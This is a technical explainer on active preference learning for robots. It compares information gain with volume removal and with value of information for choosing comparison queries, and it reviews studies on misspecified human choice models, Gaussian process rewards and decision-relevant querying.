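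In these simulations, the researchers mainly measured accuracy by how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, using the same average cosine similarity as Sadigh's driving experiments. They did not measure how good the robot's behaviour would be if it used the learned weights. Cosine similarity favours a method that reduces uncertainty about all the weights, including those that don't affect the robot's task. The dish-carrying robot would score better on this measure after asking about the stove, even though its route never passes one.

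### What people found easy

The user studies came closer to testing the robot's decisions. Fifteen people answered questions about the Driver and Tosser simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers first asked each participant to rank the features, which were described in plain language. Each participant then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, with no "About Equal" option and without knowing which method had produced which question.

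After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information gain questions easier than the volume removal questions in all three environments (p < 0.005). Information gain also largely avoided the indistinguishable pairs that volume removal produced. This difference was significant in Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005), but was not reported as significant for the physical robot.

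At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, participants watched two trajectories, one for each method. Each trajectory was the best one according to the weights that method had learned from their answers. Participants preferred the information gain trajectory in both environments (p < 0.05). This is better evidence of useful learning than closeness of weights, because people judged the resulting behaviour, but it comes from only 15 people making one comparison in each environment. The researchers left the physical robot out of this comparison because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

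A question can be easy to answer and still give the wrong impression. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) report in *Here's What I've Learned* that people watching a robot often find its informative questions arbitrary and misleading. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 journal version of their work that such questions may make people think the robot has not learned something that it has. The score does not prevent this because, with a linear reward, the answer depends only on how the two clips differ. A robot that knows where the plates go could therefore show two clips that both put them on the wrong shelf.

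Choice entropy also does not measure how much effort a comparison takes. Two clips may have very different rewards and still be tiring to compare because they differ in six ways. To make questions even easier, Bıyık and colleagues suggest giving choice entropy more weight in the formula or favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A linear reward keeps the computation simple, because each sampled weight vector gives a reward for every trajectory. But it can fit some preferences only if designers add special features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) extended information gain to rewards that don't have to be linear.

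Their system uses a *Gaussian process* instead of reward weights. It treats the reward of every behaviour as an unknown number with a bell-shaped distribution and assumes that behaviours with similar features have similar rewards, so an answer about one pair of trajectories also shifts the estimates for similar trajectories. Because answers reveal only differences in reward, the system sets the reward at one arbitrary point to zero.

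The choice model is also slightly different:

P(person picks A) = Φ([R(A) − R(B)] / (√2 σ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. After an answer, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the system replaces it with a Gaussian that is centred on the posterior's peak and has the same curvature there.

To score a pair, the system needs only the expected reward gap between the two trajectories, μ, and the variance of that gap, g:

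IG ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(2σ² + g))) − [s / √(s² + g)] · exp(−μ² / [2(s² + g)]), with s² = πσ² ln 2

Here h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice in which one answer has probability p. The term before the minus sign is the forecast entropy, and the term after it approximates the choice entropy. Houlsby and colleagues derived this approximation by replacing the curve h(Φ(x)) with a bell-shaped one that differs from it by less than 0.003 bits at any point.

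The formula above corrects an error in the published version, which uses only half of the noise variance in the choice entropy. Bıyık repeats the error in the 2022 dissertation. If the system already knew that one trajectory was better by exactly √2 σ, it could learn nothing from the answer, yet the published formula would give the question 0.23 bits. The error does not affect identical trajectories, which score zero under both formulas.

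The simulations used Driver and a version of Tosser with two features. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted users' choices better than a linear model did. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

Choosing questions by information gain also beat choosing them at random, by a margin that depended on the test. Random movements mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car that edges forwards and backwards, so the researchers tested predictions on a deliberately varied set. They warn that with too many test trajectories, most of them dull, random questions can seem to do as well as information gain or better.

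In a study with a real robot, ten people taught a Fetch arm to play a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each participant gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. With those two features, a linear reward can favour harder or softer shots and those further left or right, but its best shot is always at an extreme, so a target in the middle can never be the best one.

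Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions that tested the learned rewards. They then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9:

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

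A Gaussian process combined with information gain did significantly better than each alternative on both measures (p < 0.05). With ten people and five test questions each, the difference in predictions was 37 correct out of 50 rather than 31. The gap in ratings is clearer, as random questions lowered the average rating by 1.8 points and a linear reward lowered it by 3.5. In this task, the form of the reward therefore mattered more than the choice of questions.

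The extra flexibility makes the computation heavy when there are many features. Bıyık and colleagues note that a designer must still choose the features, since a complete trajectory contains too many numbers for the Gaussian process to use directly.

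## What if the model of how people answer is wrong?

Information gain avoids hard questions by using the choice model to identify them, so it can start to select them again if the model assumes people answer more reliably than they do. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the accuracy of this model limits their method.

### Why a high beta favours near-identical clips

Suppose a robot can ask about one of two pairs of clips:

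- In Pair X, the rewards differ by 0.1, and either clip is equally likely to be the better one.
- In Pair Y, the rewards differ by 2, and the robot is 70% sure which clip is better.

With the rationality coefficient β at 1, a person picks the better clip of Pair Y 88.1% of the time. The robot therefore predicts that the clip it favors will be picked with probability 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119, or 65.2%, so the forecast entropy is 0.932 bits. Subtracting the choice entropy of 0.527 bits leaves an information gain of 0.405 bits. Pair X has a higher forecast entropy, 1 bit, but its choice entropy is 0.998 bits, so its gain is only about 0.002 bits.

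The table repeats the calculation for higher values of β:

| β | Person picks better clip of X | Gain from X (bits) | Person picks better clip of Y | Gain from Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 88.1% | 0.405 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.160 | over 99.9% | 0.881 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 0.881 |

As β rises, the choice entropy of both pairs falls towards zero, leaving only the forecast entropy. Information gain then ranks two-option queries in the same order as volume removal, and the evenly split pair ranks first. For these two pairs, the order reverses at a β of about 41, where the model predicts that people will pick the better clip of Pair X 98% of the time. Identical clips still score zero at any β, but clips that differ very slightly can score almost a full bit.

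The wrong β also distorts what the robot learns from the answer. If the person's real β is 1, their answer about Pair X is hardly better than a coin toss. But a robot that assumes a β of 100 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in favour of whichever clip the person picks. Nearly half the time, the answer is wrong and the robot gives the truth a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

A designer who judges people's consistency correctly can still get β wrong through the choice of units. Because β multiplies the reward, recording distances in centimetres instead of metres has the same effect on that part of the reward as raising β a hundredfold, unless the prior over the weights changes to match. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every feature to have the same variance under random movements.

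### Choosing the question and reading the answer

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that any active learner uses its model both to choose data and to draw conclusions from them, so an error in the model harms both steps. They studied learners that predict a numerical outcome and showed that information gain has no term for whether the chosen questions resemble the cases the learner will face later. This matters less when the model is right, because what the learner infers from unusual questions also applies to ordinary ones.

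*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) separately tested the β used to choose a query and the β used to interpret the response. A simulated person gave three kinds of feedback about movement across a coloured grid: demonstrations with a β of 0.1, comparisons with a β of 10, and emergency stops with a β of 1. The system used information gain to choose what to ask for. Four versions of the experiment covered each combination of using the correct β or a default of 1 for the two steps. The β used for choosing mattered a great deal in this set-up, because the default made comparisons look less reliable than they were. In a second set-up, where the default overestimated the reliability of all three kinds of feedback, the β used for interpreting had a significant effect.

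When Ghosal and colleagues chose queries at random, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Answers from someone who never makes mistakes fit the true reward at any β, so a low estimate only makes learning more cautious. But each wrong answer counts against the true weights, and the penalty grows exponentially with the assumed β. With a reward gap of 1, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 27% if β is 1, but only 0.7% if β is 5. They therefore recommend erring on the low side, which is sound advice for interpreting answers. However, their first active test shows that a low estimate can still lead the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

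In the tests, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated person was reliable. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β. A demonstrator can choose among many uninformative movements, which a well-chosen comparison leaves out.

Choosing questions well matters more when answers are noisy, provided the model describes the noise correctly. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noise increased both the number of queries needed and the relative advantage of active querying. The paper attributes this to information gain's ability to distinguish uncertainty about preferences, which more answers can reduce, from noise in the answers.

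### Estimating how reliable a person is

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how well they did. In simulations, fitting β this way helped even when the person was short-sighted or fixated on extreme moments, but not when the person was systematically optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. They also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using a deliberately slippery control. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The procedure assumes that people can adopt somebody else's preferences when asked, and that they are equally reliable about their own.

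The system can also learn β during the real queries. Bıyık and colleagues give two ways to do this. The system can average the information gain about the weights over the possible values of β, which requires a fresh sample of weights for each value. Or it can treat β as another unknown and maximise information about all the unknowns together. This takes less computation, but some queries may then reveal more about the person's consistency than about their preferences. Bıyık and colleagues used the second method in their simulations with an unknown δ (the smallest difference a person can perceive). Learning was slower in these simulations than when δ was known in advance.

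With a linear reward, the choice model contains only the product of β and the weights, so the answers cannot be used to distinguish a consistent person with small weights from an erratic person with large ones. If the prior allows weight vectors of any length up to 1, the system can therefore learn that somebody is less reliable than the designer assumed, because shortening the vector has the same effect as lowering β. Once the vector has reached length 1, the system cannot learn that somebody is more reliable than assumed.

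A single β also ignores differences between one person's answers. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, asked 13 people to compare vibrations from a game controller and to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each rating set the noise for that answer, from 9.0 for "very unsure" down to 0.01 for "very sure". If one vibration is better by 1 unit, the model expects a person to choose it 54% of the time with a confidence of 1, 72% with a confidence of 3, and almost always with a confidence of 5. (These figures leave out a small amount of background noise that the model adds to every answer.)

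After 40 comparisons, the system correctly predicted 92.3% of the participants' choices in a validation round. The test was fairly easy, since three of its four pairs set the predicted best vibration against the predicted worst or a middling one, and one of those three was a repeat with the positions swapped. The study had no group without confidence ratings, so it cannot show how much the ratings helped. The ratings also affected only how the system interpreted answers. It could not know a person's confidence before asking, so it chose every query using one fixed noise level, and that choice was as vulnerable to a wrong noise level as before. The "very sure" setting treats a confident mistake as almost impossible, which carries the risk that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

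### Telling people where to look

People can also answer unreliably because they overlook something. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that brings the person closer to the choice model by saying what to pay attention to. The robot starts with demonstrations and works out which features the person neglected in them. It keeps what it learned about the other relevant features, but discards its estimates for the neglected ones. Before each query, it can then tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that. With a separate β for each feature, the choice model becomes

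P(person picks A) = exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) / [exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) + exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(B))]

The robot sets βₗ to zero for each feature it has not named. Comparing two clips with the same value for the named feature then gives no information gain, however much they differ in other ways.

In simulations with a robot arm, discarding the unreliable estimates raised the reward of the behaviours that the robot rated highest. The average improvement over ordinary information gain was 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, and the largest was 30.8%, in one configuration after four queries. When the demonstrations had neglected just one feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it then declined with more answers. The answers described only the named feature, so they didn't show how to balance it against the others. The length of the weight vector was also capped at 1, so a growing weight on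 that feature left less room for the other weights.

Twelve people then answered ten queries for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the corrected prior and with or without explanations. The corrected prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the workload. The setup was favourable, because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told participants what goals to pursue. Participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

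### When options are too different to compare

In the standard choice model, a larger reward gap always makes an answer more reliable. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when the options have too little in common. Their model assumes that each person has an ideal point, and that judgements get noisier as an option gets further from it:

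P(person picks A) = F([d_B² − d_A²] / [σ₀√(d_A⁴ + d_B⁴)])

Here d_A and d_B are the distances of the two options from the person's ideal, σ₀ sets the overall noise, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two distances. Suppose a thermostat estimates that somebody's ideal room temperature is 20 degrees, when it is really 21. With σ₀ at 0.3 and a logistic curve for F, the person picks 21 over 19 degrees 97% of the time. They pick 20.1 over 19.9 only 71% of the time because the two feel alike, and 30 over 10 also 71% of the time because both are far from what they want. Under a model with constant noise, the choice between 30 and 10 would be the easiest of the three.

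Nadagouda and colleagues' method, Info-Synth, combines this model with information gain. It centres each pair on the current estimate, separates the two options along the direction of greatest uncertainty, and searches for the best distance between them. In tests on artificial data, Info-Synth did about as well as an existing method for composing queries when there was very little noise, and better when there was more. They note that the existing method was not designed for their choice model. They also tested their approach on recorded preferences for text summaries and on a simulated mobile robot, but did not ask people any new questions. The results therefore support Info-Synth as a way of finding good queries under the model, but don't show whether people's reliability really falls off in this way.

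### Questions that show no progress

Even with an accurate choice model, information gain can make users think the robot is not learning. *Improving through Interaction* explains why. The system looks for options with equal expected rewards, so that the answer is unpredictable, and with features that are far apart, so that the question is easy to answer. If the features of the available behaviours fill a ball of radius 1 and the weight vector has length 1, rewards range from −1 to 1. Two options with a reward of 0 can be 2 units apart, but two with a reward of 0.8 can be at most 1.2 units apart. The search therefore moves towards a reward of 0, halfway between the worst behaviour and the best. As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, the options become mediocre to the person too, even though the robot has learned well.

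The objective in the main text is not information gain, although the appendix gives the correct formula. The main-text version computes the first entropy from the most probable weight vector instead of averaging the forecast over all the candidates. If the dish-carrying robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner liking speed, asking about speed has an information gain of 0.268 bits. The main-text formula gives zero, because the entropy of the answer under the most probable weight vector equals the average entropy across the candidates. The argument about mediocre options still holds if the posterior is symmetrical around the best estimate, since options with equal rewards under that estimate then also split the averaged forecast evenly.

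The proposed alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, a search method that samples behaviours from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that the user ranks highly. The samples in CMA-ES improve over time, but they can be too similar to tell apart. CMA-ES-IG sorts a larger sample into clusters and shows the user the centre of each one. "IG" stands for information gain, but the algorithm never calculates it and relies on the spacing between clusters to make the options distinct.

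In simulations, 100 users each ranked four options 30 times. The table shows how closely the learned weights matched the true ones (average cosine similarity) and the average true reward of the options shown, both averaged over the session:

| Number of features | Information gain: similarity | CMA-ES-IG: similarity | Information gain: reward shown | CMA-ES-IG: reward shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
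| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Regret, which measures the quality of the final choice, followed the same pattern as similarity. Information gain had lower regret with four features (0.12 against 0.27) and higher regret with 16 (1.24 against 0.76). So with few features, it learned best, but the options it showed did not reflect what it had learned. With many features, it also learned less well, and with 32 it took over six seconds to compose each query, compared with about five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* suggests that many dimensions may cause trouble partly because information gain can favour regions with little data, where the candidates disagree only because each extrapolates differently.

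Fourteen people then compared information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG by teaching a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They rated CMA-ES-IG higher than information gain for adapting to their feedback (5.18 against 4.48, p < 0.01), even though with all three methods they could press a button at any time to see the behaviour that the system currently predicted they would like best. The size of this difference is uncertain because the main text describes a nine-point rating scale and the appendix a seven-point one. Participants also preferred CMA-ES-IG to information gain overall, with an average rank of 1.48 against 0.63, where 2 was the best possible (p < 0.01). Information gain was not significantly harder to use, which fits the earlier finding that its questions are easy to answer. The study measured what people thought of the teaching process,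 and the learned weights could not be checked against their true preferences.

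## When does information gain ask about things that do not affect the decision?

With a correct choice model, information gain avoids questions that people cannot answer, but it can still select questions whose answers don't help with the decision. The dish-carrying robot only has to choose a speed, yet information gain ranks a question about the stove with a certain answer (1 bit) above a question about speed with a noisy answer (0.278 bits). This happens because information gain measures the reduction in uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty affects the decision.

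Under the general test in *Revelation Control* (2026), extra information has value only if every policy that ignores it does worse than the best policy that uses it. A robot that ignores the stove answer does just as well as one that uses it, so the answer has no value by this test.

Wasting one question matters little if many more follow. But suppose the owner has ten traits that don't affect the task, each with two equally likely values that a single question reveals with certainty. A robot that greedily maximizes information gain then asks about all ten before it asks about speed. In a session of ten questions, its uncertainty falls from 11 bits to 1 bit, but its expected payoff stays at 0.5. Ten questions about speed would have raised the expected payoff to 0.98.

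### Where irrelevant questions come from

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes three causes of such waste, which can occur together.

Many different weights may lead to the same best behaviour. Suppose the robot can carry dishes in three ways, with (speed, clearance) scores of (1, 0) for fast, (0, 1) for careful and (0.75, 0.75) for balanced. The weight vector has length 1, and its direction is equally likely to lie anywhere from all weight on speed to all weight on clearance. The fast movement is best for the about 20% of owners who weight speed more than three times as heavily as clearance. The careful movement is best for the 20% at the other end, and the balanced one is best for the remaining 59%.

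If owners never make mistakes, half would pick fast over careful and half would pick careful, so asking them to compare the two gives one bit of information. But whichever they pick, the balanced movement remains the robot's best choice, with an expected reward of 0.955 against 0.900 for the movement they picked. The answer therefore has no value when looking only one query ahead. Comparing fast with balanced gives less information, 0.73 bits, but has a value of 0.026 because the answer "fast" would change the robot's choice.

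The fast–careful question is useful if the robot can ask another, since the answer shows which extreme to compare with balanced next. Once the robot knows that its owner belongs to the middle 59%, further questions are wasted because no answer can improve its choice. Comparisons between other movements can still halve the remaining range of weights, and those that do have an information gain of 1 bit. For this reason, a method that compares the best behaviours under two different weight vectors has found the best trajectory sooner than one that maximizes information gain.

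Some weights matter to only a few behaviours. If one trip in 50 passes the stove, and keeping the right distance on that trip earns a reward of 1, the stove answer is worth 0.5 × 1/50 = 0.01 per trip, compared with 0.3 for the speed answer. The stove question is worth more than the speed question only if more than 60% of trips pass the stove, but its information gain is 1 bit whether 2% or 100% of trips do.

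The system may also learn the reward in one setting and use it in another. Designers often collect answers in simulation because it is safer, or ask about short texts because long ones take more effort to judge. Information gain does not depend on which behaviours will be available later. If the dish-carrying robot moves to a narrow kitchen where every route passes the stove and only one speed is safe, the stove answer becomes worth 0.5 and the speed answer becomes worth nothing, but the two information gains remain 1 bit and 0.278 bits. In three simulated transfers, systems learned more useful rewards when they chose questions using scores that depended on the new setting than when they used information gain.

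### Little information means little value

Information gain does tell us one thing about value, which is how large it can be. Let S be the span of the rewards, meaning the gap between the highest and the lowest reward that any behaviour can have under any of the possible weights. Let I be the information gain in *nats*, the unit that results from using natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Then

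VOI ≤ S × √(I/2)

Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* for algorithms that must decide what to compute next, and the same proof works for queries. Let p be the current probabilities over the weights, pₐ the probabilities after answer a, and V(p) the highest expected reward of any behaviour under p. The value of information is the average of V(pₐ) over the answers, minus V(p).

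1. Let b be the best behaviour after answer a. Its expected reward under pₐ is V(pₐ). Its expected reward under p is at most V(p), since b may not have been the best choice before. So V(pₐ) − V(p) is at most the change in the expected reward of b alone.
2. That change is limited by how much probability the answer moves from some weights to others. This amount, T, is the *total variation distance* between p and pₐ, and equals half the sum of the absolute changes. Moving a probability of T can change an expected reward by at most S × T.
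3. Pinsker's inequality says that T ≤ √(D/2), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of pₐ(w) × ln[pₐ(w)/p(w)] over all w.
4. Averaging over the answers shows that the value of information is at most S times the average of √(D/2). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. The average of D is the information gain I, which gives the bound.

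Query 2, about speed, comes close to this limit. Its information gain is 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats, and S is 1, so the bound is √(0.193/2) = 0.310. The actual value is 0.3. Each answer shifts exactly 0.3 of the probability mass, so the first two steps hold with equality. Jensen's inequality also holds with equality, because the two answers have the same divergence. The entire 0.010 gap therefore comes from Pinsker's inequality.

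*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes an exact limit on the value of a given amount of mutual information. This limit, introduced by the information theorist Ruslan Stratonovich, is the highest expected utility that anyone could achieve with that much information if they could design its source freely. For a choice between two equally likely preferences, the most efficient source is equally reliable whichever preference is true. Query 2 has this property, so no other source of 0.278 bits could be worth more than 0.3 to this robot.

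For the stove query, the bound is 0.589 and the value is 0. The bound can therefore be used to rule out questions with almost no information, but not to choose among the others. Even for ruling out questions it is loose, because cutting the information to a hundredth only cuts the bound to a tenth. A query that supplies 0.01 bits could still be worth up to 5.9% of the span.

No similar formula gives a minimum value for an informative question, and Tuisov shows that this holds even when both questions being compared are relevant to the decision. Suppose the robot must also decide which way to point the mug handles and whether to put the best glasses in a hot drying cabinet. The owner is equally likely to want the handles on the left or the right, and a mistake is a loss of 0.01. There is a 10% chance that the glasses would crack, which would be a loss of 1. An answer about the handles supplies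 1 bit and is worth 0.005, while an answer about the glasses supplies only 0.469 bits but is worth 0.1, twenty times as much. Both answers can change what the robot does, but entropy doesn't account for the size of the loss from a mistake. The ratio between the two values grows without limit as the loss from pointing the handles the wrong way approaches zero.

### Better rewards and better routes

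Experiments with simulated delivery robots show how much a more accurate reward can improve behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced CRED, which samples weight vectors from the current posterior, keeps a varied subset, and finds the best route under each one. It then scores every pair of routes by information gain. An outer search also changes the map, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find the map whose best pair scores highest.

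The experiments tested CRED with ten simulated users in two environments. In GridWorld, a robot crossed a 15 × 15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learned on one map and then had to find its way on others. The second environment used street data from OpenStreetMap. The training network had 9 junctions and 12 streets, with distances from 1 to 5, while distances in the test networks went up to 405.

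The table gives the final results on the test maps. "Reward lost" is how far the robot's reward fell short of the best possible, judged by the user's true weights, so it measures regret rather than errors in the weights. "Actions matched" is the share of positions where the robot chose the action it would have chosen with the true weights.

| Method | GridWorld: reward lost | GridWorld: actions matched | Streets: reward lost | Streets: actions matched |
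|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, random routes | 4.43% | 92% | 0.33% | 99% |
| Routes near the best for the average weights | 6.32% | 93% | 0.62% | 99% |
| CRED without map changes | 4.54% | 92% | 1.72% | 98% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 98% | 0.01% | 100% |

Compared with the best alternative on each measure, CRED lost 84% less reward in GridWorld and 97% less on the streets, but the share of actions it matched was only 5 and 1 percentage points higher. On the streets, the robot already matched about 90% of actions before the first question, because every user's reward strongly favoured reaching the destination. The 97% reduction is also small in absolute terms, from 0.33% of the reward to 0.01%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

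Tung and colleagues argue that small differences in matched actions can conceal large differences in how well a robot follows its user's preferences. Their GridWorld results support this. CRED's rate of matched actions was only 6 points higher than that of information gain on random routes, but it lost 0.70% of the reward instead of 4.43%. A few wrong turns can account for most of the regret, so the number of wrong actions, like the number of bits gained, doesn't measure how much reward the robot loses.

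CRED and its closest competitor both used information gain but differed in the questions available to score, so these results do not show that information gain wasted questions. CRED only compares routes that are best for some plausible user, and if two weight vectors have the same best route, the pair scores zero. This avoids some irrelevant questions without changing how questions are scored. On unfamiliar maps, the restriction did not help by itself. Changing the maps alone had mixed results. When Tung and colleagues added map changes to the method in the second row, its loss fell from 6.32% to 4.77% in GridWorld but rose from 0.62% to 3.49% on the streets. Only the combination of the restriction and map changes did better than random routes.

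*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a grid of feature values. Its method reached 0.998 in a lunar landing game, 0.979 when carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 in street navigation. In a user study, the researchers told 25 people what to prefer, and each person then answered six queries per task. The method's median correlations were 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the best alternative. The difference for the coffee task was not significant.

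The later study reports neither regret nor matched actions, and neither can be inferred from a correlation. In the example with three ways of carrying dishes, an owner who cares only about speed has a direction of 0°, and one who cares only about clearance has a direction of 90°. If the true direction is 30° and the robot has learned 60°, the correlation is only 0.87 (over a grid on which the two features vary equally and independently), but the robot still chooses correctly because the balanced movement is best for both directions. If the true direction is 15° and the robot has learned 20°, the correlation is 0.996, but the robot picks the balanced movement when it should pick the fast one, and loses about 5% of the reward.

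### Every decision has its own measure of uncertainty

Defenders of information gain have a good reply, which starts from the fact that value of information is itself a reduction in uncertainty. Let U be the reward the robot expects to lose by not knowing its owner's preferences: the average reward it would get if it knew them, minus the highest expected reward it can get now. For the dish-carrying robot, U is initially 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It falls to 0.2 after an answer about speed and stays at 0.5 after an answer about the stove. On average, an answer does not change the reward the robot would get with full knowledge, so the expected fall in U equals the value of information.

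The general result goes back to a 1962 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot. His *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984) works out the measure of uncertainty for three tasks. If the task is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error, the measure is the variance. If the task is to guess which possibility is true, with one point for a correct guess, it is the probability that the best guess is wrong. If the task is to report a probability for every possibility, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one, it is entropy.

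The same three queries therefore have different values in different tasks:

| Task | Uncertainty before asking | Value of Query 1 (stove) | Value of Query 2 (speed) | Value of Query 3 (same clip twice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a speed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Choose a distance from the stove | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess which of the four owners it is | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Report probabilities for the four owners, logarithmic score (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0.278 | 0 |

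In the last row, the values are the information gains. A robot with that task starts with an expected score of log₂(1/4) = −2. The stove answer raises it to −1 and the speed answer only to −1.722, so the stove query is the best one for this robot.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, shows why the logarithm has a special place among ways of scoring reported beliefs. Suppose that a scientist must report a probability distribution q for an unknown w. Bernardo requires the score to be *strictly proper*, meaning that an honest report has a higher expected score than any other, and *local*, meaning that the score depends on q only through the probability that it gives to the true w. If the score is also smooth, it must have the form

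A × log q(w) + B(w)

where A is a positive constant and B(w) does not depend on the report. The best report is then the scientist's actual posterior, so an experiment raises the expected score by A times its information gain. The B terms cancel, because the average of B(w) over all possible posteriors equals its average under the prior.

Honesty is easy to defend as a requirement, but locality is harder to justify, as a blog post about the theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, says. Under locality, if the true temperature is 25 degrees, a forecaster who expected 24 scores no better than one who expected 10, provided both gave 25 the same probability.

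Lindley intended the information measure for experiments done to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. DeGroot replies that the distinction is less sharp than it looks, because choosing a measure of uncertainty amounts to choosing a decision problem. DeGroot also rejects an argument that entropy is special because it is additive, meaning that the expected information from two observations equals that from the first plus that from the second given the first. Every measure of this kind has that property, including those in the first three rows of the table.

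Sometimes one answer is at least as useful as another whatever the task. Suppose that a clearer video raised the reliability of the speed answer from 80% to 90%. Randomly reversing one in eight of the more reliable answers would make them equivalent to the less reliable ones, so anyone with the more reliable answers could do at least as well in any task. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. The first source then also lowers every measure of uncertainty, including entropy, by at least as much on average.

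Most pairs of queries are not related in this way. Adding noise cannot turn an answer about the stove into one about speed, or the reverse, so which query ranks higher depends on the task. The same can be true of two versions of one signal. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives a simple decision problem in which changing the signal's noise raises expected utility but lowers mutual information.

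### When nobody knows how the reward will be used

Bernardo's argument was meant for scientists, who often have no clear idea what their results will be worth. Houlsby and colleagues make the same case for machine learning, noting that a designer may not know in advance how errors will be penalised or which cases the system will face, or may want it to do well under many different penalties. This can also apply to a reward that a robot learns from its owner and will keep using for years.

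The square-root bound makes this argument more precise. If the entropy left over a finite list of possible weights is H nats, learning the weights exactly would supply H nats of information. By the bound, this could not improve any decision by more than S × √(H/2). The robot's expected regret therefore has the same limit in every decision that depends on those weights, including decisions nobody has foreseen. With 0.02 nats of entropy left, the expected regret is at most 10% of the span. Reducing U for one task does not limit the expected regret in other tasks in this way.

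Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove related results for prediction from data, where the unknowns can be continuous. They compare the best predictor that uses only the data with the best one that is also given the true parameters. Under the logarithmic score and some regularity conditions, the gap in expected loss shrinks at least as fast as d/(2n), up to a constant, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. They use bounds on this gap to derive bounds for other loss functions.

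These guarantees can be very loose. If only two sets of weights remain possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats means the robot is about 99.7% sure which is right. Its expected regret is then at most 0.3% of the span, far below the 10% that the guarantee allows. A system that kept asking until the guarantee was strong would ask far more questions than most of its decisions require.

More decisions make more questions worth asking, provided the decisions are separate. De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate one, with the two payoffs added. If the dish-carrying robot gets a second job that takes it past the stove, with a reward of 1 for keeping the right distance, the stove query becomes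 worth 0.5 and the speed query remains worth 0.3, so information gain now ranks them correctly.

Adding an option to an existing decision can instead remove a query's value. Suppose the robot could also move at a medium speed, which every owner rates at 0.8. It would choose that speed without asking. After the answer "fast", moving fast would also have an expected reward of 0.8, so the speed query would no longer have any value.

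### A robot with one known task

None of this helps the robot that only carries dishes along one route. Its designers know what the reward will be used for, and they don't need the robot to report probabilities for its owner's traits. In the session with ten irrelevant traits, information gain would have prepared the robot well for decisions about those traits, which it never makes, but the one decision it has to make would be no better than a guess.

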